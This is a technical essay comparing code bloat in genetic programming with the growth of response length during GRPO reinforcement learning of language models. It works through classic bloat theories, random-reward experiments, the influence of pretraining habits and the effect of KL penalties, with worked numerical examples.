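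The assumption of separate logits is the least realistic. A language model uses the same parameters for all possible responses, not a separate number for each, so an update that favours one long proof may also lengthen answers to unrelated questions, or change the wording of proofs without changing their length. Length mass is cruder still, because it counts every ordinary token equally, even mid-sentence, while most of the change in length may depend on a few places where the response could realistically have ended.

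Studies of entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's outputs are, give some idea of how well such formulas work in practice. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for small natural gradient steps, the change in entropy is minus the learning rate times the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage. This has almost the same form as the result for length. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between covariance terms of this kind, computed for tokens, and the entropy changes in actual training runs. The paper suggests that the optimiser is the cause, since the theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and the training runs used a different optimiser. The covariance between length and score might predict better or worse than this, but the simplicity of the algebra doesn't show that it predicts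 well.

### Why the covariance is positive

Neither Price's theorem nor length mass explains why longer items score better. Frank describes the Price equation as a notation for change, and extends it to Bayesian updating, Newton's method and most common ways of training neural networks. Because the equation covers so many processes, its application to both bloat and verbosity is weak evidence that they have a common cause. The equation does narrow the search, because any explanation of growth in either system must include the source of the link between length and score, or the reason the assumptions behind the formula fail.

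The link can also be hard to see in ordinary training statistics. In genetic programming, all programs usually face the same fitness cases. GRPO compares responses only with others to the same prompt, but a graph of length against accuracy often combines many prompts. Suppose an easy prompt has seven correct responses averaging 300 tokens and one incorrect response of 200. A hard prompt has one correct response of 1,100 tokens and seven incorrect ones averaging 1,000. Across both prompts, correct responses average 400 tokens and incorrect ones 900, so training would seem to strongly favor shorter responses. Yet within each prompt the correct responses are 100 tokens longer on average, and each prompt's group of responses has a positive length mass.

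The covariance must also stay positive for growth to continue. If the eight responses in the earlier example were the only ones possible, replicator dynamics would raise their average length from 500 to 600 and then stop, because only correct responses would remain and all advantages would be zero. In genetic programming, crossover keeps creating programs of new sizes, including tiny ones that selection rejects, so the covariance can persist for many generations. A language model has no crossover, so any longer responses must come from the updated policy's next samples.

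## Gradient updates in place of crossover and mutation

Three theories of bloat attribute it to the way crossover makes new programs. Language-model training never splices one response into another, so these theories don't apply directly to long responses. Language models could still bloat, because evolved programs do so even when mutation is the only operator. The evolutionary system most similar to a language model, which samples programs from a grammar, avoided bloat, but perhaps for a reason that doesn't apply to GRPO.

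### Replication accuracy

According to the replication accuracy theory, a program spreads by having children that behave as it does. Late in a run, crossover rarely improves a program and often breaks it, so a child that works as well as its parent has an advantage over most of its siblings. Inactive code makes such children more likely because crossover within that code doesn't change the program's behavior.

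Suppose a program has 20 nodes, 10 of them active, and crossover replaces the subtree at one random node. If every replacement at an active node breaks the program, half of the children fail. With the same 10 active nodes in a program of 200 nodes, only 5% fail. The two programs have equal fitness, but the larger one produces almost twice as many working children.

Very large programs seem to become almost immune to crossover. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon ran two benchmark problems for up to 600 generations and found that subtree crossover stopped being disruptive once programs reached a size of about a million. Even longer runs in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* used only crossover and produced trees of almost 400 million nodes. In earlier long runs, the trees in the final populations shared a core of working code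 next to the root, surrounded by a large mass of ineffective code.

Crossover can also copy small trees accurately. In one of the crossover-only runs, a population of 48 settled within a few generations on a small tree with high fitness, and crossover kept reproducing it for a million generations. More than 90% of the trees had five nodes. Two other runs found similar solutions, but after thousands of generations crossover produced bloated versions of them.

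Other experiments suggest that the theory is at best part of the explanation. Walter Tackett used a less destructive crossover that makes many children from each pair of parents and keeps only the best, and code growth was no lower. Sean Luke stopped crossover from cutting into code that can't affect the output whatever it contains, such as a branch that the program multiplies by zero. Such code no longer protected programs and became much rarer, but growth continued, and even increased, through other kinds of redundant code. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* also reports tests of the theory and calls it incomplete.

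The theory assumes that parents pass their own code to their offspring. A response has no offspring, so its inactive text can't protect anything from one generation to the next. Longer responses are also less likely to be repeated exactly. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the policy repeats a particular 10-token answer about 35% of the time and a particular 100-token answer about three times in 100,000.

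### Removal bias

The removal bias theory attributes code bloat to a size difference between the pieces that crossover removes and those it inserts. In the term 0 × (x + 3), for example, a crossover inside x + 3 can remove at most three nodes, but it can insert a piece of any size and the product will still be zero. Poli and colleagues add that inactive code tends to sit low in the tree, where subtrees are smaller than average. The children that keep their parent's fitness are therefore larger than the parent on average, and the next generation starts from them.

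Terence Soule tested this idea with two modified crossovers. One kept a child only if it was strictly better than its parents, and the programs almost stopped growing. The other also kept equally good children, and the programs grew substantially, though less than with ordinary crossover. This fits the theory, which depends on replacements that leave fitness unchanged.

Luke objected that the strict version fills the population with copies of parents, which could hold back growth by stalling evolution. But average fitness rose faster than with ordinary crossover, so evolution hadn't simply stalled. Soule and Heckendorn later found that, as the theory assumes, crossover did more harm when it removed a larger branch, while the size of the inserted branch made little difference.

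A gradient update doesn't remove or insert subtrees. Verbosity still faintly resembles code bloat, because the amount of harmless text in a correct response has a lower limit of zero but no upper limit. In genetic programming, a harmless insertion becomes part of the program that crossover edits next, so insertions can accumulate over hundreds of generations. Extra paragraphs can't accumulate in this way, because the policy generates each response from scratch.

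### Crossover bias

Crossover leaves the average size of programs unchanged but spreads the sizes out. The crossover bias theory attributes bloat to the many tiny programs that result. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, gave theoretical and experimental evidence that repeated crossover pushes the sizes toward a particular distribution. For trees in which every operation has two inputs, the share of trees with n operations approaches

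share(n) = (1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ × pⁿ

Here C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and the constant p sets the average size. At p = 0.4 the average tree has 29 nodes, but 12% of the trees are a single leaf and about 28% have five nodes or fewer. No tree with five nodes or fewer can compute x² + x + 1, the target of the toy run described earlier. Selection would discard most of these small trees, which would raise the average size, and crossover would then produce more small ones.

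Experiments by Dignum and Poli support the theory. Populations that started close to this distribution bloated more easily than populations created by the usual methods. They also found that a limit on program size, a common remedy for bloat, speeds up growth early in a run because it increases the number of small programs.

Gradient training has no operator that, like crossover, keeps producing very short responses. If a policy's shortest responses are usually wrong, training makes them rarer, so selecting against them adds less and less to the average length.

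### Bloat without crossover

To test whether bloat requires crossover, Langdon and Poli evolved programs with mutation alone. The programs steered an artificial ant along the Santa Fe trail, a standard test problem in which the ant collects food from a winding path with gaps. The programs grew when selection depended on fitness and did not bloat when selection was random.

Langdon (1998) then took away the population as well. On the same ant problem he compared ordinary evolution with methods that change a single program step by step. Hill climbing rejects changes that make the program worse, and a strict version accepts only improvements. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse program, usually less often as the search goes on. He ran each method with two kinds of subtree mutation, which he called unbiased and length neutral:

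| Search method | Unbiased mutation | Length-neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | Bloat | No bloat |
| Hill climbing, ordinary and strict | Bloat | No bloat |
| Population | Bloat | Bloat |

Langdon concluded that bloat has two causes: operators with no length bias tend to sample bigger trees, and competition within a population favours longer programs because they usually reproduce more accurately. Replication accuracy can matter even without crossover, because a mutation can also fall in inactive code, where it does no harm.

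Banzhaf and Langdon used an even simpler model, without program trees. As Poli and colleagues describe it, the model represented each individual only by its fitness, the size of its active code and the size of its inactive code. Mutation changed the two sizes without favouring growth or shrinkage. The model still produced effects very similar to those in real runs, but it leaves out so much detail that it is hard to tell whether the causes are the same.

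Soule and Heckendorn's experiments with single-node mutation also linked growth to destructive operators. This mutation normally replaces one node with another that takes the same number of inputs, so the program stays the same size. It can favour longer programs because they withstand its damage better, but those programs have to come from somewhere else.

Bloat can therefore occur without crossover even in genetic programming. Still, all these searches change a stored program, or a simplified stand-in for one, and pass the changed version on. GRPO also scores the responses in a group against each other, but training doesn't copy the best one, so Langdon's point about accurate reproduction doesn't carry over. His point about unbiased operators assumes a search with no length preference, but a pretrained policy already has one. A system that keeps no programs at all is a fairer test.

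### A grammar in place of a population

Ratle and Sebag built such a system in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*. It builds expressions using a grammar, which is a set of rules. One rule might turn an expression into an operation on two smaller expressions, and another might turn it into a single variable or constant. Each rule's weight starts at 1, and the system chooses among the permitted rules with probabilities proportional to their weights. It applies rules until no unfinished expressions remain.

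In each generation the system writes 500 programs from scratch and scores them. It multiplies a rule's weight by 1.001 for each of the two best programs that uses the rule, and divides it by 1.001 for each of the two worst that uses it. Occasionally it also raises or lowers a weight at random by about 1%. Then it discards all the programs. If both of the best programs and neither of the worst use a rule in every generation, the rule's weight doubles in about 350 generations.

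The task was to rediscover a law from materials science that describes how far a spring and a damper, mounted side by side, stretch over time under a constant force. The grammar allowed only formulas with consistent physical units, so a program could not add seconds to metres. Ratle and Sebag ran the system 20 times and compared it with standard genetic programming, giving each two million program evaluations per run.

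Program size stayed almost constant in the grammar system. In standard genetic programming, it dropped at first and later rose exponentially until the end of the run. The best program from standard genetic programming was very small, even though most of the population was very large. The better of two versions of the grammar system found the correct law in five of the 20 runs, and standard genetic programming never found it.

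Ratle and Sebag designed the experiment to test whether introns are useful. If introns were useful, the grammar system should have either produced them or performed worse without them, and it did neither. They argued that without crossover, nothing led the system to build longer programs, and programs didn't need protection from damage. An inactive branch in a good program disappears with that program, and only the weights of its rules can carry over.

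The resemblance to a policy goes beyond the use of random sampling. The probability of each rule is a softmax of the logarithms of the weights, so the log weights act as logits. The update adds about 0.001 to a rule's logit for each of the best programs that uses it and subtracts the same amount for each of the worst. This resembles a GRPO update, and the differences are mainly in how much information each system uses:

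| | Stochastic grammar | Language model with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kept between rounds | Rule weights | Model weights |
| Samples used in the update | Two best and two worst of 500 | All responses in a group |
| Credit for repeated choices | Once per program | Once per token |
| Each choice depends on | Current symbol and, in one version, its level in the tree | Prompt and all earlier text |
| Starting point | Equal weights | Pretrained model |

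The difference in credit may matter most for length. For example, a grammar might have only two rules for an expression, one that makes an operation and one that makes a leaf, and pick the operation 40% of the time. A good program has four operations and five leaves, and a bad one has one operation and two leaves. Because both programs use both rules, the grammar update raises and lowers the two weights by the same factor, and the grammar still picks the operation 40% of the time.

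A policy gradient changes the logit for an operation by the number of operations in the program minus the expected number, multiplied by the advantage and the learning rate. The good program has four operations in nine choices, where 3.6 are expected, so the difference is +0.4. The bad one has one operation in three choices, where 1.2 are expected, so the difference is −0.2. With advantages of +1 and −1, the operation's logit rises by 0.6 times the learning rate and the leaf's falls by the same amount, so the next programs tend to be larger.

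So the grammar system may have avoided bloat partly because it gives no extra credit for repeated rules. The real grammar had 125 kinds of unfinished expression, so the cancellation would have been less exact than in this example. A depth limit on the rules, set at 30 or 40 in some tests, also restricted size.

Without such restrictions, a grammar could easily produce growth. In the two-rule example, the average program has 1/(1 − 2q) nodes, where q is the probability of choosing an operation. Raising q from 40% to 45% doubles the average from five nodes to ten. PIPE, an earlier system, also samples programs from a stored distribution, but it keeps separate probabilities for every position in the tree, and this store gets deeper and wider as the best programs grow. Replacing crossover with sampling removes one cause of bloat but does not guarantee constant size.

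### Shared parameters

When crossover lengthens one child, every other program in the population stays the same. A gradient update that lengthens responses to one prompt can also lengthen responses to others, even where the extra length does not increase the reward, because the same weights produce all of them.

A simplified model shows how this happens. Just before choosing the next token, a language model has computed an internal vector h from the text so far. The logit of the end token is the dot product of h with a vector of weights w:

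end logit = w · h

Suppose training changes only w. An update on text 1 shifts w along h₁, so it changes the end logit after text 2 by an amount proportional to h₁ · h₂. The more similar the two internal vectors are, the more the change carries over to text 2. Real updates also change the other layers, which makes the effect harder to predict, but they still change weights that the model uses for both texts.

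Suppose the model learns on hard problems to continue after its first answer and check it, and this lowers the end logit at that point by 0.5. On an easy question with a similar internal vector, the end logit falls by 0.4. If the model used to stop there 90% of the time, it now stops about 86% of the time. If all responses to the easy question are still correct, training on that question does not raise the logit again.

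A language model uses the same parameters at every position in a response, as well as for every prompt. If it has the same probability q of adding another check each time it reaches an answer, it writes q/(1 − q) checks on average, which is one check at q = 0.5, three at q = 0.75 and nine at q = 0.9. A modest increase in q can therefore make a response several times longer. Inserting code at one place in an evolved tree normally has no such effect elsewhere in the tree. Programs with subroutines are a partial exception, because a change to one subroutine affects every place that calls it.

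Sharing weights across prompts can also keep responses short. An update that favours brief answers to easy questions may cut off useful work on hard ones, and the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. In the usual picture of bloat, each program carries its own excess code, whereas a language model may learn to be long-winded on prompts where length helps and carry the habit over to others.

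Ratle and Sebag encountered a small version of this problem. One form of their system used the same rule weights at every level of the tree, although a rule that suits the top of a formula may not suit the bottom. Only the other form, which had separate weights for each level, found the correct law. A language model can do better than the simple grammar because its internal vectors contain information about the prompt and the position, but it still has to learn during training when a habit applies.

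### Sampling errors and redundant checking

Language models arguably do suffer something like crossover damage, since one badly sampled token in the middle of a calculation can spoil the answer. If each of 50 essential steps has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, the answer is right about 60% of the time. Redundant steps that catch such errors would protect the answer, much as inactive code protects a program from crossover.

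Subtree crossover makes one cut per child however large the program is, so inactive code lowers the chance that the cut hits something important. Standard crossover and mutation affect a smaller fraction of a tree as it grows, and some researchers have designed mutation operators to remove this advantage for larger programs. Padding doesn't protect a language model's output in the same way, because the model samples every token. Adding 500 idle words to a 50-step calculation leaves each step as likely to go wrong as before. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a calculation with 100 essential steps has a 37% chance of being right.

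So idle words are no protection against sampling errors, but active checking can be. Suppose each check repairs a wrong answer 80% of the time and spoils a right one 2% of the time. Starting from the 50-step calculation, accuracy changes as follows:

| Number of checks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% |
| 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 96.4% |
| 3 | 97.3% |
| 4 | 97.5% |

The first check adds 30 percentage points to accuracy, so it is not bloat, even though it finds nothing wrong most of the time. Deleting it from a single correct response might make no difference, just as with inactive code, so its value can be measured only by the model's accuracy over many samples. The fourth check adds about 0.2 points, which is hard to call significant. In practice the gains may shrink faster, because a model that has made a mistake once may make it again while checking.

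An intron helps only its program's offspring and leaves the program's own fitness unchanged, whereas a useful check in a response raises that response's own expected score. An ordinary correctness reward can therefore favour the check without inheritance.

Training models at different temperatures, which control how random the sampling is, could test the objection. If models write checks mainly to recover from unlucky samples, training at a lower temperature should produce fewer checks. Similarly, the replication accuracy theory predicts that evolved programs will grow less when crossover or mutation is less disruptive. If a model checked just as much at low temperature, the checks would probably be there to catch reasoning mistakes that don't depend on chance, or be a habit from before reinforcement learning.

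## Length habits inherited from pretraining

The search-space theory is the only classic theory of bloat that does not rely on crossover or inheritance. It attributes growth to the number of possible programs of each size, so in principle it could apply to any search over objects of variable length, including a model's responses. But it assumes that the search itself favors no particular length, and a language model has already learned length preferences before reinforcement learning starts.

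### Why long programs are more numerous

The argument, which Langdon and Poli made in 1997, has four steps:

1. Above a certain size, the distribution of fitness hardly changes with size. A random program of 200 nodes is about as likely to reach a given fitness as a random program of 100.
2. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with size, so far more long programs than short ones have any given fitness.
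3. As a run goes on, improvements become rare, and most of the successful new programs are only as fit as the existing ones.
4. A search without a size preference therefore finds mostly longer programs that do the same job.

Poli and colleagues illustrate the first step with trees made of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Three input variables have eight possible combinations of values, so a tree could compute any of 2⁸ = 256 functions. For each function, they plot the share of trees of each size that compute it. As the trees get larger, each share settles toward a fixed value. Proofs give the same result for tree-shaped programs without side effects and for machine code without loops.

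The second step is to count the trees. A tree with n gates has n + 1 leaves, each of which can be any of the three variables. Multiplying the number of ways to label the leaves by the number of possible tree shapes gives about 3 billion trees with 10 gates and 7 × 10¹⁹ with 20. If a function's share of the trees has settled, about 91% of the trees of up to 30 gates that compute it have exactly 30 gates. Many of these trees contain redundant code. For example, NAND(x, x) means "not x", so applying it twice adds three gates without changing the result.

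The theory also depends on how the search samples programs. When selection ignores fitness, the programs in a population stop growing, even though the search space contains just as many long programs as before. Crossover edits existing programs, on average without changing their size, instead of drawing new ones from the whole space.

### Probability instead of counting

Long responses outnumber short ones by an even wider margin. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of 200 tokens. A response drawn uniformly from all those of up to 200 tokens would be gibberish and would almost certainly have the full 200.

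A language model gives some responses far more probability than others, so longer responses aren't more likely just because there are more of them. The probability of a given length is the sum of the probabilities of all responses of that length, and these sums total 1 across all lengths, however many responses there are. Suppose the end token has a 1% probability at every position. A response of exactly 200 tokens is then only about a third as likely as one of exactly 100. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ times as many 200-token responses, but nearly all of them have negligible probability.

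The counting argument describes an untrained model better than a pretrained one. If every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary were equally likely, the end token would come up on average once in 100,000 draws, and responses would average 100,000 tokens. Pretraining instead teaches the model how long a proof, an email or an answer to a simple question usually is. The theory's first step also fails, because accuracy depends on length when a hard problem needs written working or a response runs into the token limit.

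A weaker form of the theory might still hold. A correct answer has many plausible longer versions, which might restate the question, repeat a check or add a summary. A verifier that grades only the final answer gives them all the same score. Perhaps training drifts toward these versions because there are so many of them.

Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 0.4 to a plain correct answer, 0.1 in total to a thousand equally likely padded versions of it, and 0.5 to one wrong answer. Under replicator dynamics, all correct responses grow by the same factor, so the plain answer stays four times as common as the padded versions combined. Under a policy gradient with a separate logit for each response, the plain answer at first gains about 22 times as much probability as all the padded versions combined, because each padded version is so rare. The number of padded versions gives them no advantage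 in either case, because they only share a fixed amount of probability.

The number of versions would matter if developers added an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The bonus favours equal probabilities among responses with equal scores, so the thousand padded versions would together far outweigh the plain one. Without such a bonus, the model's existing habits matter more than the number of versions, and a neutral verifier does not remove padding that the model already writes.

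### What base models already do

Liu and colleagues tested six base models, which have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning, on 500 questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. All six could already solve some of them. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, also wrote phrases such as "wait", "Aha" and "verify the problem". Many people had thought this kind of self-reflection emerged in R1-Zero during reinforcement learning.

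R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but the benefit is unclear. For each question on which R1-Zero reflected at least once in eight attempts, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. A model may reflect more in attempts that are already going badly, so this doesn't prove that reflection is useless.

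The checking habit existed before reinforcement learning, but responses became about eight times as long during it. Correct responses averaged 621 characters in the base model and 4,965 in R1-Zero, while incorrect ones went from 1,039 to 8,206. Pretraining can therefore explain where the checking came from, but not why responses grew so much longer. Part of the increase may come from the way GRPO's loss treats long responses.

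The starting habits also depend on the prompt template, the fixed text that developers put around a question. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base often continued the question instead of answering it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better without one. It averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests with no template, 26.5% with its own family's template and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined directly to their answers.

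An unsuitable template can make reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is. In a smaller Qwen model, training with suitable questions brought scores with all the templates to about 40%, so part of the gain came from recovering ability that the template had suppressed. Templates can also make length curves misleading. If a template makes the model keep writing after its answer, early training may shorten responses simply by restoring the model's usual stopping point.

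A base model's score can also be a poor guide to how well it will do after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, extra pretraining on mathematics, including questions joined to answers. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score from 0.1% to 20.7%. The version without the extra pretraining started higher, at 3.3%, but reached only 6.8%. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two checkpoints, or saved stages, from the training of OLMo-2, an open model. Both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems, but in their best runs the same reinforcement learning raised one to 8.5% and the other to 55%.

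### Which habits training amplifies

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, which makes it hard to trace a habit to its source. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models on public data. The data included three collections of worked solutions in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 each used a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on grade-school mathematics problems.

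The models' outputs quickly converged on one format, and the others almost disappeared. In a typical run with a 150-million-parameter model, this happened during the first pass through the training questions, at the same time as the largest gain in accuracy. The model's chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end, which fits with its responses becoming less varied.

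Models usually converged on the format that was most accurate at the start, but there were exceptions. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but switched almost entirely to TinyGSM during reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix but ended up using OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start. Its final accuracy was lower than in the first run. A larger model, with a billion parameters, ended up writing mostly in prose, although prose was its rarest format at first and TinyGSM was more accurate.

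The starting frequencies are therefore an unreliable guide to what training will amplify. Each format has its own typical length, so if training makes a model switch from brief code to detailed prose, the average response gets longer even if the solutions contain no more padding than before. A standard genetic programming run begins with random programs, so it has no ready-made styles to switch between.

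Training also made the models more uniform in details that can't affect the answer. A model that had used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptions in its code gradually settled on one kind. A habit that starts as one of several can therefore spread without improving the score.

### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing habits, it may need little information from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on the test set MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on correctness. Accuracy also rose, at different speeds, when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, but the model didn't change when there were no rewards.

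Much of the gain came from the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run it. It was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed fixed, this shift would have added about 10 points, or nearly half of the gain. The estimate is rough because the model may have used code on easier questions. But making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

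Other models lacked this useful habit. OLMo2-7B and the Llama models gained little or got worse under random rewards. One version of OLMo2 already wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of its solutions without code.

Rewards assigned by coin toss raise and lower each token's probability equally often on average, so it is odd that they favour any habit. Shao and colleagues proposed that GRPO's clipping rule creates a bias toward tokens that are already common. For a token with a probability of 0.9 and a clipping margin of 20%, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, and the lower limit is 0.72. Clipping can therefore block some downward pushes but no upward ones. For a token with a probability of 0.01, both limits are within reach. When the researchers disabled clipping, the gains were no longer reliable, though some runs still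 improved by chance.

Chen et al. (2026) disagree about the cause in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They found that clipping made the model's outputs less varied, but that this alone was not enough to improve accuracy. They proposed instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. They also reported gains that could not be explained by contamination (test questions in the pretraining data).

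Contamination is nonetheless a serious problem for the Qwen results. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60%, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. In that case, training would still amplify something from pretraining, but not a useful way of solving problems.

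Mao and colleagues used synthetic problems, so memorised test questions can't fully explain their results. They took one OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and another after 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text. They had each checkpoint write a set of responses, then trained both checkpoints on both sets with identical random rewards. The table shows accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points over 16 runs each.

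| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

Chen et al.'s explanation can't account for the difference between the two checkpoints, because both learned from the same responses and the same accidental rewards. Something in the later checkpoint made it react more strongly. The best runs exaggerate the effect, though, and the averages may too. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so large random changes in both directions would tend to produce a positive average.

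A second experiment gives clearer evidence of existing habits. Mao and colleagues took a slightly later checkpoint and replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, training with random rewards raised accuracy on real test problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contained no problem to solve, but it could still make the model write in its mathematical style, which the updates could then strengthen.

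### Length when the reward is random

Shao and colleagues' main results concern accuracy and the use of code, so they don't establish what random rewards do to length. In theory, the expected length mass is zero, but individual groups still push length up or down. If four of the eight responses from the earlier example are rewarded at random, the length mass is typically about 430 in either direction, compared with +800 when the reward depends on correctness. Over 100 such groups, the length mass adds up to 80,000 with correctness rewards, while with random rewards it mostly cancels, typically leaving about 4,300 in either direction. Length should therefore wander slowly under random rewards, much as program size does when all programs have the same fitness.

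The clipping bias could push this drift in one direction, depending on the model's habits. It favours what the model is already likely to do after finishing an answer, whether that is stopping, if the end token has a probability of 0.9, or checking the answer, if the model nearly always does so. A change of style could have a larger effect. If Qwen's code solutions averaged 600 tokens and its prose solutions 400, the rise in the share of code solutions from 65% to 95.6% would lengthen the average response from 530 to 591 tokens.

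Experiments with partly random rewards offer only indirect evidence. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares clean rewards with rewards containing 10% noise in Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Median response length fell during training in both models under both conditions. This is another case without length growth, but the noisy reward still carried most of its information.

A better test would train one base model many times on purely random rewards, with and without clipping, and record the length of its responses. The result would need a different interpretation than in genetic programming, where random selection stops bloat. Random rewards leave a language model's habits and any bias in the optimiser in place, so its responses could still get longer.

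## KL regularisation toward a reference model

During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty toward a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, can also restrain length by keeping the model close to its habits from pretraining. In theory, even a weak penalty limits how far length moves when the reward does not depend on length. But if each token adds a little reward, the same penalty can hold length almost steady and then fail to contain it when the per-token reward rises only slightly.

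### The objective and its optimum

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π is from the reference model:

KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / ref(y))

The sum is over all possible responses y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a policy always gives the same response, its divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, when the reference gives that response half the time, and 6.9 nats when the reference gives it once in a thousand times.

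Training with the penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π‖ref)

where β is the price of one nat in units of reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that does this best:

π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward, and Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

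J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π\*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) adds the condition that the reward is bounded above, which guarantees that Z is finite. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The derivation does not depend on where the reward comes from (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026), so the formula covers both reward models and verifiers.

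The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities of two equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For example, if the reference model gives a plain correct answer four times as often as all its equally rewarded padded versions combined, so does the optimal policy.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). In the earlier example of eight responses, half of them correct, correct responses average 600 tokens and incorrect ones 400. At β = 1, the optimal policy is correct 73% of the time and averages 546 tokens. At β = 0.1, it is correct more than 99.99% of the time and averages 600. Lowering β further adds almost no length, because the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference model restricted to its correct responses.

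DeepSeek-R1-Zero went far beyond this, with correct responses about eight times as long as its base model's. A filtered model's responses would also get longer, because it would answer more of the hard questions, which need longer solutions, but that is unlikely to explain so large an increase. Real training can miss the optimum because a network with shared parameters may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman argues that lowering β then pushes the policy toward a small number of correct outputs, but the argument does not determine whether these are short or long.

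### The nearest equivalents in genetic programming

Standard genetic programming has no equivalent of the KL penalty. Selection compares programs with others in the current population, and does not depend on how far the population has moved from the first generation. That generation is random, so staying close to it would hardly be useful.

The closest equivalents to KL regularisation in genetic programming act on program size alone. Size-fair crossover chooses an inserted subtree of about the same size as the one it replaces, so a child stays close to its parent's size. Operator equalisation, which Dignum and Poli developed from the crossover bias theory, sets a target number of programs for each range of sizes and rejects children whose range is already full. Runs that use it are almost free of bloat. A later version adjusts the target during the run toward the sizes with the best fitness.

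Operator equalisation directly controls the distribution of program sizes. A KL penalty applies to the whole distribution over text, where length is one of many properties that can change.

### A small bonus for every token

Suppose the reference model ends its response with a probability of 0.01 at every token, so that responses average 100 tokens. The reward includes a small bonus for each token, as it might if the reward model favoured long answers, and is otherwise the same for all responses. The optimum multiplies the probability of a response of length L by exp(L × bonus/β). The result is another policy with a constant stopping probability:

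new stopping probability = 1 − 0.99 × exp(bonus/β)

Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters:

| Bonus/β | Mean length | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 133 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 199 | 0.3 |
| 0.0075 | 393 | 1.6 |
| 0.009 | 953 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | about 19,900 | 193 |
| above 0.01005 | no finite optimum | – |

Quadrupling a bonus that had raised response length from 100 to 133 tokens would lengthen responses a further 150-fold or so. A developer who saw only the first increase might conclude that the KL penalty was limiting length.

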